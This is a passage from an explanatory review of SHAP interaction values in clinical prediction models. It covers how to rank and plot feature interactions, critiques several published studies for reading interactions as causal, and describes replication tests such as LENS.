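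None of these studies tested whether clinicians can read a patient's SHAP interaction terms. The closest work appears to be a 2020 conference paper, cited in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), on whether doctors can interpret additive models with built-in pair terms. A future test should ask clinicians to predict the model's output if a feature changed, as well as whether the display seemed clear. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on a different kind of data, describes a study in which clinicians' comprehension often differed from their own assessment of it. In another study in the review, more complex explanations reduced understanding.

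### What the model does and what treatment would do

Changing H from 1 to 0 lowers the younger patient's predicted risk from 11.9% to 2.9%. The 2.9% is the model's prediction for people under 50 with normal blood pressure, not a forecast of what would happen to this patient on medication. A drug might lower the patient's blood pressure without undoing the damage that high blood pressure has already caused. The high blood pressure might also be a sign of kidney disease, which would remain. Clinicians interviewed by Röber and colleagues raised the same concern about counterfactual explanations, since a change in the prediction does not always match a change in the patient's actual risk.

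The distinction is easiest to miss when the treatment is one of the model's features. In *Interpreting the risk of postoperative post-neuraxial puncture-site pain after cesarean section*, He, Yan and colleagues (2026) followed 473 women who had a caesarean under spinal and epidural anaesthesia. Anaesthetists injected 266 women with nalbuphine and ropivacaine along the path of the epidural needle, and gave the other 207 ropivacaine alone. The next day, 35.7% of the nalbuphine group had pain at the puncture site, compared with 72.5% of the other group. The researchers trained an XGBoost model with the treatment as a feature.

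For one high-risk patient, they used a waterfall chart to describe how the lack of nalbuphine, an age of 20 and a BMI of 31.4 "synergized" to raise the predicted risk. A standard SHAP waterfall, with one bar per feature, cannot show whether the effects of the three features reinforced one another or only added up.

The study by He and colleagues gives little support for choosing the treatment by age. A plot of the interaction between treatment and age seemed to show that nalbuphine reduced the rise in predicted risk among women over about 35. But the treatment's association with pain did not differ significantly between women under 30 (odds ratio 0.26) and women of 30 or over (odds ratio 0.17; P = 0.521). This test does not rule out a difference, especially since it divided the women at 30 instead of 35.

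Even a significant interaction would not have shown that nalbuphine helps older women more, because clinicians' preferences and departmental protocols determined who received it. Other aspects of care may have differed between the groups, and the model would not separate their effects from the drug's. He and colleagues state that their model cannot estimate how much an individual patient would benefit. Answering the question would require a randomized trial large enough to compare nalbuphine's effect between age groups.

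## Finding patterns across many patients

One patient's matrix shows how the features combined in a single prediction. To find out whether a model generally treats high blood pressure differently in younger and older people, an analyst has to compare the matrices of many patients. The usual procedure has three steps:

- compute an interaction matrix for each patient in a group that the model did not see in training;
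- average the absolute size of each pair interaction over those patients, and rank the pairs;
- plot the strongest interactions patient by patient, against the values of both features.

### Ranking the pairs

The patients should be ones the model was not trained on, because a flexible model partly memorises its training data. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators*, trained a random forest on 432 children to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured its accuracy by AUC, which is 1 if the model ranks every child with sepsis above every child without it and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. The AUC was close to 1 for the training children but 0.887 for 352 children from another hospital. Some of the interactions behind the training predictions are probably chance patterns in the training sample.

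The ranking uses absolute values because positive and negative interactions cancel when averaged. In the fever-and-cough tree, the pair interaction is 20 for half of the patients and −20 for the other half, so the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 20. More generally, if the features are independent and the analyst averages over the reference population, every pair interaction has a signed average of zero, so the signed average cannot show whether two features reinforce each other.

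Vaid, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning to Predict Mortality and Critical Events*, used a heatmap to show interactions across a whole group of patients. They trained XGBoost models on 1,514 patients with COVID-19 at one New York hospital to predict death and critical events such as admission to intensive care. Most interactions contributed less to the predictions than the features did on their own. The exception was acute kidney injury, which interacted strongly with glucose, lactate dehydrogenase (a marker of tissue damage) and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation). However, the kidney injury feature came from diagnosis codes entered by staff during the hospital stay, so some codes may have been entered after the deterioration the model was supposed to predict.

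A heatmap like this can make interactions look less important than they are, because each off-diagonal cell shows only half of an interaction. There are also far more pairs than features (2,628 pairs from 73 features in the COVID-19 data), so many small interactions could together make up a large part of a prediction.

An average can also hide an interaction that is large in a few patients. The following invented example compares two pairs of features in log-odds.

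| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 1.0 in 2% of patients, 0 in the rest | 0.05 in every patient |
| Mean absolute interaction | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 99th percentile of absolute interaction | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Largest effect on the odds | multiplied by 2.7 | multiplied by 1.05 |

Pair B ranks higher by the mean, although pair A matters far more for one patient in 50. Lundberg and colleagues found the same problem with single features in their mortality model, where rare but large effects always raised the predicted risk. They explain that an abnormal measurement can signal early death, but few measurements signal an unusually long life.

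A second ranking, by the 99th percentile or by the share of patients whose interaction exceeds a chosen size, would find pair A. Finding very rare interactions also requires a large sample, because one that affects 1 in 1,000 patients will appear in only about two patients out of 2,000.

### Vertical spread in a dependence plot

A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per patient, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the model just adds up a separate effect for each feature, the interventional rule gives the same SHAP value to all patients with the same measurement, so the dots form a single curve. Interactions spread the dots vertically, because a measurement's SHAP value then depends on the patient's other features.

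Subtracting a pair's interaction term removes the spread that the pair causes. The table shows this for the previous section's invented blood pressure model, in which high blood pressure adds 1.5 to the log-odds for people under 50 and 0.5 for older people.

| Patient | SHAP value of blood pressure | Half of the interaction with age | SHAP value minus that half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, high pressure | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
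| 50 or over, high pressure | 0.56 | −0.19 | 0.75 |
| Under 50, normal pressure | −0.31 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| 50 or over, normal pressure | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.25 |

Before the subtraction, patients with high blood pressure have dots at two heights, 0.94 and 0.56. Afterwards, all these dots are at 0.75, the main effect. In a larger model, any spread that remains comes from other interactions. If the dots are still spread out after the analyst subtracts the terms for every pair, at least three features interact.

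Because SHAP values include only half of each interaction, a reader who estimates its strength from the vertical spread will underestimate it.

An analyst can see how two features interact by plotting the pair's term by itself, with one feature on the horizontal axis and the other shown by colour, and then swapping the two. For a product of two independent features, the term is c(x_i − m_i)(x_j − m_j), and each value of x_j gives a straight line that crosses zero where x_i equals its average, m_i. Swapping the features can make the pattern easier to see, especially if one has only two values. The point where the interaction changes sign depends on the reference population, so it is not evidence of a clinical threshold.

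### Blood pressure, age and sex in the mortality model

Lundberg and colleagues used these plots to study a model of mortality in the general US population. Their data came from a national health survey that examined 23,808 people between 1971 and 1974, and a follow-up study that recorded who had died by 1992. They kept the 14,407 people who had both follow-up data and common health measurements. The dataset had 79 features and included 4,785 deaths. The model was an XGBoost survival model with a maximum tree depth of 4, and its output was in log-hazard.

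The dependence plot for systolic blood pressure showed predicted risk starting to rise between 120 and 140 mmHg, as in earlier medical research. Among the many people with a recorded pressure of 180 mmHg, the SHAP value for blood pressure ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the same reading multiplied the predicted hazard by anything from 1.2 to 1.8. Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age and found that most of the spread followed age, with higher SHAP values for younger people.

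They then split the plot in two. One plot showed the SHAP interaction value of blood pressure and age. The other showed the rest of blood pressure's SHAP value, which is its main effect plus its interactions with features other than age. The heights of a person's dots in these two plots add up to the height of their dot in the original. The split confirmed that age caused most of the spread.

The result applies to relative risk. Older people have a much higher baseline death rate, so high blood pressure could still add more deaths among them. The interaction may also come partly from the correlation between age and blood pressure, because the calculation used the path-dependent rule.

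The model also gave men a higher risk than women, by about 0.6 in log-hazard, which is equivalent to about seven years of age. Because men had the higher risk at every age, the SHAP values for sex did not clearly show how the gap changed over a lifetime. The age–sex interaction values showed that it was widest near age 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that more men than women die of cardiovascular disease around that age. This is plausible, but the model predicted death from any cause, so the plot cannot show whether it is true.

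### White blood cells and urea in the kidney model

The second model predicted whether people with chronic kidney disease would progress to end-stage disease within four years. The data covered 3,939 patients from seven clinical centres, with 333 features recorded over 10,745 visits. Lundberg and colleagues trained an XGBoost classifier with 2,300 trees of depth up to 5. Because the model was a classifier, its interactions were measured in log-odds.

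The strongest example Lundberg and colleagues describe is an interaction between white blood cell count and blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. A high white-cell count raised the predicted risk more when urea nitrogen was also high. White-cell counts rise with inflammation, and they cite other evidence that inflammation may contribute to loss of kidney function. The interaction is consistent with that idea, but a high count may also be a sign of infection or another illness that affects the kidneys. In the plot for systolic blood pressure, predicted risk began to rise at about 125 mmHg, and blood urea nitrogen also seemed to explain part of the vertical spread.

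Each dot in these plots is a visit, and the average patient had 2.7 visits, so a few patients with many visits could create what looks like a common pattern. The paper describes dividing the visits into training, validation and test sets but does not report keeping each patient's visits in the same set. If a patient has visits in both the training and test sets, those test visits are not independent of the training data. An analyst can avoid both problems by dividing the data by patient and plotting one visit per patient.

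### Pooling patients from several hospitals

Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) describe their interaction analysis in unusual detail in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*. They studied 35,702 adults at three Japanese hospitals, of whom 10.9% died or had another major complication within 30 days. They trained each type of model three times, each time using data from two hospitals and testing on the third.

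To explain the predictions, the researchers sampled up to 2,000 patients from each held-out hospital, keeping the hospital's proportion of patients with complications. They averaged the absolute interaction values over all the sampled patients and set the main effects to zero. The resulting heatmap shows the 15 features with the greatest total interaction strength and hides values below the 80th percentile.

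Operation length was the central feature in both the XGBoost and LightGBM models. It interacted with fluid balance, age, type of surgery, C-reactive protein and serum albumin, a blood protein that is often low in people who are ill or malnourished. Nishino and colleagues neither interpret these interactions as causal nor compare their sizes between the two models.

Sampling 2,000 patients from each hospital gives all three equal weight in the ranking, although the largest hospital had 57% of the patients and the smallest had 17%. Each hospital's values come from a different trained model, so a pair could rank highly because one of the three models relied on it heavily. Separate rankings for each hospital would show whether this happened. Hiding the weaker values makes the heatmap easier to read but could remove interactions that are important only for a small group of patients.

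The interactions are measured on the model's raw scale, before a separate step that converted its output into calibrated probabilities. They therefore explain the score from the trees and do not add up to the risk a doctor would see. Nishino and colleagues state this scale but do not specify the rule for handling absent features. The rule matters because long operations often require more fluid, and such a correlation can produce a false interaction under some rules.

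### A definition that does not measure interaction

Cao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based prediction of recurrent extrahepatic bile duct stones*, studied patients who had had surgery to remove bile duct stones. Their random forest used eight features to predict whether the stones would return. To rank pairs of features, they defined a patient's interaction value as the model's prediction minus "the sum of individual feature contributions".

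If these contributions are SHAP values, the definition cannot measure interactions. A patient's SHAP values add up to the patient's prediction minus the model's average prediction of 0.092. Subtracting them from the prediction therefore leaves 0.092 for every patient and every pair, or 0 if the sum also includes the average prediction.

The definition might instead mean subtracting only the SHAP values of the two features in the pair. The result would contain the average prediction and the contributions of the other six features, so it would usually be non-zero even in a model without interactions.

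The published values differ between pairs, so the researchers must have calculated something other than the constant 0.092 or 0. Age and stone diameter have the largest mean absolute value, 0.186, followed by bile duct diameter and stone diameter with 0.152. If these values are probabilities, 0.186 is surprisingly large, because predictions between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.092 can differ from that mean by at most 0.167 on average. Other terms would have to cancel much of this interaction.

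Cao and colleagues label all ten of their top pairs "synergistic", and each has a positive signed average. But the fever-and-cough tree shows that a signed average is a poor measure of synergy. They also calculated the ranking on 1,258 patients, 881 of whom were in the training set. The model's AUC was 0.97 for the training patients and 0.83 for 105 patients from another hospital, so the ranking may partly reflect overfitting.

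Their dependence plots are better evidence of an interaction. For example, among patients with stones of about 20 mm, stone diameter had higher SHAP values when direct bilirubin (which rises when bile cannot drain) was at least 50 μmol/L than when it was below 30 μmol/L. An interaction would produce this vertical spread.

The study also bases clinical advice on its results. For a 65-year-old patient with an 18 mm stone whose risk factors "interacted strongly", it recommends monthly liver tests, frequent ultrasound scans and active treatment. A high predicted risk might justify closer monitoring whether or not the features interact. Neither the risk nor the interaction is evidence that the treatment would prevent new stones.

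### An interaction between age and surgery

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) move more explicitly from prediction to treatment in *Age-dependent effects of surgical approach in T3b differentiated thyroid carcinoma*. They used US cancer registry data on 6,920 patients whose tumours had grown into the strap muscles at the front of the neck. Guidelines recommend removing the whole thyroid in such cases, and surgeons had done so for 6,638 of the patients. They had removed only one lobe in the other 282.

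Liu and colleagues trained a random survival forest, a version of the random forest for survival times, and found that age had the strongest interaction with the type of surgery. They then fitted a conventional survival regression, adjusting for features such as tumour size, spread to lymph nodes and radioactive iodine treatment.

| | Under 45 | 45 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of death after removing one lobe, relative to the whole gland | 3.26 | 0.85 |
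| 95% confidence interval | 1.30 to 8.22 | 0.58 to 1.24 |

The ratio of the two hazard ratios was 0.26 (P = 0.008). Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the whole gland benefits only patients under 45, and that removing one lobe is a reasonable alternative for older patients.

Two patterns in the SHAP plots that seem to support this conclusion result largely from the method. The interaction values changed with age among patients who had one lobe removed but stayed close to zero among those who had the whole gland removed. Liu and colleagues treat this asymmetry as an important finding, but when a feature has two values, the interaction is larger in the rarer group. If surgery is independent of the other features, its interaction with age is about 24 times as large for patients who lost one lobe, because the other group has about 24 times as many people.

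The plots also showed negative interaction values starting at about age 45 for patients who had one lobe removed, which the study presents as support for a treatment threshold. But an interaction value has to change sign somewhere, and for a pattern that rises or falls steadily with age, this usually happens near the middle of the group's age range; the median age here was 49. The regression split patients at age 45 because an earlier analysis of the same patients had suggested it, so the P value probably overstates the evidence.

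### Why the interaction does not show who benefits

As in the nalbuphine study, nobody assigned the treatments at random, so even a precisely estimated interaction would not establish a benefit. The two groups differed before surgery. The patients who had one lobe removed were slightly older, and 82% of them had no cancer in their lymph nodes, compared with 46% of the others. The regression could adjust for these differences, but not for other illnesses, the reason for the operation or how much of the muscle the tumour had invaded, which the registry does not record.

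Such unrecorded differences can create an interaction even if the operation makes no difference to survival. Suppose that, among patients under 45, the ten-year risk of death is 1% for those in good general health and 20% for those with another serious illness. Surgeons may prefer the smaller operation for people who are already ill. If 18% of the younger patients who have one lobe removed are seriously ill, but only 3% of those who have the whole gland removed are, the death rates are:

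- one lobe removed: 0.82 × 1% + 0.18 × 20% = 4.4%;
- whole gland removed: 0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 20% = 1.6%.

The study's figures for patients under 45, 4.5% and 1.6%, are almost the same as these. If serious illness is equally common in both groups of older patients, the two groups have the same death rate. A tree model trained on these data would correctly learn an interaction between age and surgery, and it would predict well for patients whose surgeons choose operations in the same way. But giving a younger patient the larger operation would not improve their chance of survival.

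The causes of death in the real data make this kind of explanation plausible. Patients who had one lobe removed died less often of thyroid cancer than those who had the whole gland removed (1.8% versus 3.0%), but more often of other causes (10.6% versus 6.6%). These figures cover all ages and do not adjust for age or tumour stage, so they do not prove that confounding explains the result in younger patients.

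Adjusting for radioactive iodine may also remove part of the larger operation's benefit from the comparison. Doctors give the iodine after surgery, and Liu and colleagues argue that removing the whole gland helps it work, so some of the benefit may come through this treatment.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge possible selection bias, unrecorded illnesses and the small number of younger patients who had one lobe removed, but argue that stratifying by age and adjusting for recorded differences dealt effectively with the imbalance between the groups. That argument holds only for the differences that the registry recorded. Sarpong and Commey say that treating attributions as causes requires a separate, explicit causal model, and they list doing so without one among the common failures of attribution studies.

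A randomised trial would provide much stronger support. It would randomly assign patients within each age group to one operation or the other, with the age boundary and the interaction test fixed in advance. Other illnesses would then be equally common, on average, in the two operation groups, whether or not anyone recorded them. The trial would need about 550 younger patients for each operation to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.6% and 4.5% in ten-year mortality. Testing whether the benefit differs between younger and older patients would require more patients.

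If such a trial is impractical, a well-designed observational study could provide weaker evidence. It would need to record why each patient had their operation, their other illnesses and the extent of the tumour, and compare patients for whom either operation was a realistic option. It would also have to treat radioactive iodine as part of the treatment plan rather than as a characteristic patients had before surgery. The SHAP interaction could be a reason to study age, but the estimate of benefit would come from comparing the treatments.

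### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. It asks for the exact output that the study explains, the definition of each feature, the reference data and any sampling. It also asks whether the displayed values are signed, absolute, normalised or cut off at a threshold. For pair interactions across a group of patients, a report should state:

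- the output scale, and whether the explanation applies before or after calibration;
- the rule for absent features, and the background patients if the rule uses them;
- the interaction index, and whether the values are whole pair interactions or halves;
- how many patients the analyst explained, how they were selected and whether any were in the training data;
- how the analyst combined repeated visits, hospitals or separately trained models;
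- the mean absolute interaction, a high percentile such as the 99th, and any cut-off that hides weaker pairs;
- the model's average prediction for each combination of the two features, with the number of patients in each;
- who decided on the treatment, if a treatment is one of the features.

The number of patients matters most for rare combinations. In the thyroid study, only 90 of the 6,920 patients were under 45 and had one lobe removed, so the main claim about younger patients depends on about 1% of the data.

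The wording should also make clear that an interaction is a pattern in the model's predictions. In their sepsis study, Li and colleagues describe the interaction between C-reactive protein and procalcitonin, another marker of infection, as a joint contribution within the fitted model, and present such patterns as ideas for further research. Similarly, one could say that in the mortality model, high blood pressure raised the predicted log-hazard more in younger people than in older people. Saying that high blood pressure does more harm to younger people would be a claim about the disease and would require other evidence.

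## Testing whether an interaction is real

Suppose an analyst finds that a model treats high blood pressure differently in younger and older people. Before relying on this finding, the analyst needs to answer three questions:

- Is the explanation exact for this model, or is the interaction a calculation error?
- Would the model learn the same interaction from a new sample of patients?
- Does the interaction exist in the population that the patients came from?

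The answers to these three questions can differ. If someone trains deep trees on randomly generated outcomes, an exact algorithm will correctly report many interactions, but trees trained on new random outcomes will have different ones. If a dataset contains two noisy measurements of the same characteristic, different models may repeatedly learn an interaction with the wrong measurement. Checks such as row sums and brute-force recalculation answer only the first question. The other two require other models and other data. Even an interaction that exists in the population does not show who would benefit from treatment.

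### Comparing with a model that cannot interact

The simplest check is to train a second model whose trees each have only one split, and compare how well the two models predict for new patients. The second model can't include interactions on the scale where the trees' outputs are added. If it predicts as well as the first, interactions contribute little to the first model's accuracy.

Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Becerra-Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio...*, ran this test on data from Chile's national health survey. They trained XGBoost models on 4,104 people to identify those with high blood pressure, using 54 inputs, none of which were blood pressure readings. They evaluated the models on 1,412 people from other census areas.

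| Model | Cross-validated AUC | AUC for held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| One test per tree | 0.8740 | 0.8888 |
| Interactions allowed | 0.8769 | 0.8898 |

Allowing interactions raised the held-out AUC by only 0.001, which could easily be chance. The study gives no confidence interval for this difference, but the 95% interval for the difference in AUC between the full model and one that used only age, sex and waist-to-height ratio was 0.012 wide.

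The interactions were also small. Among 400 of the held-out people, the strongest pair, age and sex, had a mean absolute SHAP interaction value of 0.0244 in log-odds. The whole interaction is twice that, about 0.049, which is enough to multiply the odds by 1.05. The paper describes the interactions as one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the main effects. That is true for age, which had a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.19. For sex the mean was 0.16, and the whole interaction with age was about 30% of that. The interaction is therefore a noticeable part of how the model uses sex, although it hardly affects the model's accuracy.

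AUC is also a weak measure for this test, because it depends only on how a model ranks people. The table compares the risks in the invented blood pressure model, which are treated as true, with those from the best-fitting model without an interaction.

| Patient | Share of population | True risk | Risk without an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, normal pressure | 37.5% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Under 50, high pressure | 12.5% | 11.9% | 8.6% |
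| 50 or over, normal pressure | 37.5% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| 50 or over, high pressure | 12.5% | 18.2% | 21.5% |

Both models have the same AUC because they rank the same groups lowest and highest in risk. The order of the middle two groups does not affect AUC, since their true risks are equal. Yet the model without an interaction underestimates the risk of younger patients with high blood pressure by more than a quarter. An analyst can detect this by comparing predicted and observed risks in each group, or by using log loss, a measure that penalises inaccurate probabilities.

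### Forbidding a single pair

Limiting each tree to one split removes every interaction at once. Interaction constraints, available in XGBoost and LightGBM, allow a more specific test. The analyst lists groups of features, and a path may combine only features from the same group.

Mayer used constraints in a second model of workers' compensation claims, with ten features and up to two tests per path. The constraints let eight features interact with one another but kept the accident date and the worker's sex from interacting with any feature. In the SHAP dependence plots, the points for date and sex formed single curves, while the points for the other features spread vertically.

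To test only the interaction between age and sex, an analyst could define one group with every feature except sex and another with every feature except age. If each path has at most two tests, this prevents only age and sex from appearing together. In deeper trees, the two might still end up on the same path through a feature that belongs to both groups, so the analyst should list the features on each path to check that the constraint worked.

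The analyst then tunes the constrained and unconstrained models separately and compares their log loss on held-out patients. If the constraint makes predictions clearly worse, the pair carries information that the other features cannot replace. If it makes no difference, the interaction may be unnecessary, or another feature may have substituted for one of the pair. For example, haemoglobin differs between men and women, so a model that cannot combine age with sex might combine age with haemoglobin instead.

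### Refitting on resamples and with other seeds

To check whether a particular interaction is stable, the analyst can retrain the model and recompute the interaction for the same patients, with the same background data and settings, so that any change comes from the model. Comparing accuracy does not show whether the interaction is stable.

Changing only the random seed shows how much the interaction depends on random choices during training, such as which rows each tree uses. Bootstrap resampling is a stronger test. The analyst draws a new training set from the original patients with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. If patients come in clusters, such as hospitals or census areas, the analyst should resample whole clusters.

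The analyst should average each patient's signed interaction over the refits before taking absolute values. The following invented values are for one patient and two pairs of features.

| | Five refits | Average of absolute values | Absolute value of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.28, 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pair B | 0.30, −0.28, 0.05, −0.33, 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Both pairs seem strong in a typical refit, but only pair A has a stable effect on the prediction.

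Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues refitted their model on 25 bootstrap samples of census areas to see how the ranking of single features changed, but they did not examine interactions. Age and kidney function ranked first and second every time, while LDL cholesterol, ninth in the original model, ranged from about 7th to 33rd. Most interactions are smaller than the effects of single features, so their ranking is probably even less stable.

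Bootstrap refits can still repeat a chance pattern. Each sample contains about 63% of the original patients, so two samples share about 40% of them. If a few young patients with high blood pressure happened to die early, most refits will include some of them.

To estimate how large an interaction might be by chance, the analyst can fit a model without interactions, simulate new outcomes from it and train the flexible model on them. Any interaction the flexible model then finds is false, and repeating the process shows how large false interactions tend to be. For one pair chosen in advance, 100 repetitions may be enough. A search through many pairs needs more, because the smallest possible p-value with 100 repetitions is 1/101 and a correction for multiple tests requires much smaller ones. Gao and Sun (2026) calculate in *Beyond Interaction Scores* that keeping three of the 1,225 pairs among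 50 features would take about 63,000 refits, or five days on their computer.

### Replicating the pattern on separate data

Gao and Sun propose a method called LENS that needs only two fits, however many features there are. It works with any type of model because it uses only predictions:

1. The analyst divides the data into three parts and trains a discovery model on the first and a confirmation model on the second, using the same algorithm.
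2. For each pair of features, LENS makes a table of the discovery model's average prediction for each combination of their values. The other features take their values from real cases.
3. It removes the main effects by subtracting the row and column averages from each cell and adding back the overall average. The remaining table, r_D, contains only the interaction.
4. It makes the same kind of table, r_C, for the confirmation model, taking the other features from the third part of the data.
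5. It calculates how much of the discovery pattern the confirmation model reproduces.

The share reproduced is

θ = average of (r_D × r_C) / average of r_D²,

where the averages run over the cells, weighted by how common each value is. If the tables are identical, θ is 1. If they are unrelated, it is about 0.

In the invented blood pressure model, the remaining table has 0.375 for younger patients with high blood pressure and −0.375 for older ones. With normal blood pressure, it has −0.125 for younger patients and 0.125 for older ones. These values equal the pair interactions because the model has only two independent features. If the confirmation model's product term has a coefficient of 0.6 instead of 1.0, every cell is 0.6 times as large and θ is 0.6. If the coefficient is −0.4, θ is −0.4 and the interaction fails to replicate, even though both models contain an interaction between the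 same features.

### Why replication also needs a strength floor

Two models can share an error because they use the same algorithm. Suppose the true score is the sum of two yes-or-no features, but the tree has only three leaves. It can test the second feature on only one branch of the first, so its predictions include an interaction that is absent in the population. A tree trained on new data will probably make the same mistake, and θ will be close to 1.

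LENS therefore also considers the size of the reproduced pattern. A pair's strength in the discovery model is the square root of the average of r_D², and multiplying it by θ gives the reproduced strength. This must exceed:

- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the discovery model;
- a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs;
- 2% of the standard deviation of the discovery model's predictions.

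The 2% floor greatly reduces the number of false pairs LENS keeps when the data contain no interactions. In a test with neural networks, LENS without the floor kept an average of 403 of 1,225 pairs. With the floor, it kept a false pair in only 7 of 120 XGBoost runs on such data.

The third part of the data also provides a p-value for each pair, based on how much θ varies from case to case. If there were no real interactions, a 5% threshold would be expected to let through about 61 of the 1,225 pairs by chance. LENS uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings even when the tests are related, as they are here because they all use the same two models.

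Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor-insurance policies, using a model of the logarithm of the claim rate. The table shows two of the 36 pairs.

| | Vehicle age and brand | Vehicle age and region |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in the discovery model | 1st | 5th |
| Strength | 0.151 | 0.060 |
| Share reproduced | 78% | 3% |
| Reproduced strength | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| Strength required | 0.038 | 0.015 |
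| Average share reproduced over five splits | 90% | 10% |

The first interaction comes mainly from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year. Older cars of that brand had 0.08, and new cars of other brands had between 0.10 and 0.19. For vehicle age and region, each model learned its own corrections for new cars in each region, often from only a few hundred cars. The corrections were about as large in both models but mostly did not match. A list of the five strongest interactions would have included the one between vehicle age and region.

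Rankings were even less reliable with less data. When each model had 20,000 policies, LENS kept an average of 6.6 pairs, and only two were among the seven strongest in the discovery model. No strong pair that LENS rejected had more than 23% of its pattern reproduced.

LENS's p-values treat the two trained models as fixed, so they do not measure how much the result would change with a different split. For the pair of a driver's claims history and vehicle brand, the share reproduced ranged from 8% to 100% over the five splits. On two credit datasets, where interactions were weak, the list of selected pairs also changed considerably between splits. An analyst should repeat the procedure on several splits and report how often each pair passes.

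Dividing the data also makes weak interactions harder to find. The insurance list grew from 6.6 to 12 pairs as the number of policies per model rose from 20,000 to about 184,000. A medical study with 1,500 patients would have only 500 for each model, so if an interaction failed the test, that would be weak evidence that it does not exist.

Because LENS averages over the other features, it may miss an interaction that has opposite signs in different groups of patients. An analyst interested in one pair could instead train two models on separate sets of patients, compute the pair's SHAP interaction values for a third set, and compare the two models' values patient by patient. The same formula for θ applies, with patients in place of cells.

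### How accurately interaction values find the right pairs

Simulations can test accuracy directly, because the researcher knows which features interact. Oh did this with the same simulations used to compare ways of sampling absent features. Seven of the formulas contained interactions. For each case explained, Oh took as many top-ranked pairs as the formula had interacting pairs and counted how many were correct. SHAP interaction values from TreeSHAP had an average precision of 0.906 for random forests and 0.912 for XGBoost.

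Most of the errors probably came from the fitted models. A closely related method, k-SII with interventional sampling, had a precision of 1.00 when Oh applied it to the true formulas, compared with about 0.94 for the fitted forests and XGBoost models. When averaged over cases, TreeSHAP ranked the true pairs first for every formula, so it was more reliable for describing a model's general pattern than for ranking pairs in one prediction.

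Pairs that did not interact in the formula still received small interaction values. The largest in each case averaged about 0.04 standard deviations of the model's output, and was no smaller when the formula had no interactions. An analyst needs other evidence before treating an interaction of this size as real. The age–sex interaction in the Chilean study may be about this small, since age alone moved the log-odds by an average of 1.19.

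Gao and Sun compared ranking methods on twelve formulas, using the same XGBoost models for each method. TreeSHAP placed 87% of the true pairs in its top 15, LENS's measure of strength placed 88%, and Friedman's H², a widely used interaction statistic, placed 48%. H² divides the strength of an interaction by the total variation from the two features, including their main effects, so it can rank a tiny interaction above a large one.

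For example, suppose the true formula is 10x₁ + x₁x₂, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the fitted model adds a false term of 0.001x₃x₄. H² ranks the false pair above the true one, because it is 1/101 for the true pair, where x₁ has a large main effect, and 1 for the false pair, which has no main effects. SHAP interaction values do not have this problem, but no ranking shows where the real interactions end and the false ones begin.

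### A pair that interacts and a condition that is met

Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, reach a less favourable conclusion about TreeSHAP. They simulated outcomes from rules such as "add 1 point if x₁ and x₂ are both below 0.71". They counted this interaction as relevant to a case only if the case met both conditions, but TreeSHAP's scores did not distinguish those cases from the rest.

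The definition of a pair interaction explains much of this result. Each feature in the simulation was evenly spread between 0 and 1, so it met its condition with probability 0.71. The rule is a product of two yes-or-no conditions, which gives the following exact values.

| Conditions met | Share of cases | Points from the rule | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 50% | 1 | 0.09 |
| one | 41% | 0 | −0.21 |
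| neither | 9% | 0 | 0.50 |

The interaction is smallest in absolute size when the rule is active. Most cases meet each condition, so the average prediction already includes much of the rule's effect, and the main effects account for most of the rest. When neither condition is met, a large positive interaction offsets the two negative main effects. Ranking by absolute size puts the active cases last, and noise in the forest can hide the interaction most easily in those cases.

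The results do not conflict with those of Oh or of Gao and Sun, who tested whether a method could identify the features that interact in the formula. Vuk and colleagues asked whether a particular case satisfied the combined condition. In the fever-and-cough tree, a patient with neither symptom has the same SHAP interaction value, 20, as a patient with both. That value is correct, but it would count as an error in their test.

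LocalLSSFind counts how often two features appear together on the paths that a case follows through the forest, and checks whether the case falls above or below the threshold for each feature. With enough data, it provably finds exactly the rules that are active for the case. The proof assumes that the features are independent and that no feature belongs to more than one rule, but medical data seldom meet these conditions.

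### Equally accurate models with different interactions

An interaction can replicate with one algorithm but be absent from another model that predicts just as well. This happens most easily when features are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.99. One model predicts x₁² and another predicts x₁x₂. Their predictions have a correlation of 0.995, so ordinary data would hardly distinguish them. The table shows the explanations of both predictions for a person with a value of 2 on each feature, using the interventional rule.

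| | Model x₁² | Model x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x₁ | 3.00 | −0.99 |
| Main effect of x₂ | 0 | −0.99 |
| Pair interaction | 0 | 4.99 |
| Prediction | 4 | 4 |

Both explanations are exact. The first model has no interaction, while the second has one larger than the prediction itself.

Gao and Sun found a related problem in simulated data. They generated outcomes using an interaction between two features, then added a noisy copy of each feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with the original. With XGBoost, LENS returned the true pair and two false pairs involving copies in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, it returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. The XGBoost models did contain the interactions between the false pairs, and these appeared again in new data, but they were not in the formula that generated the outcomes.

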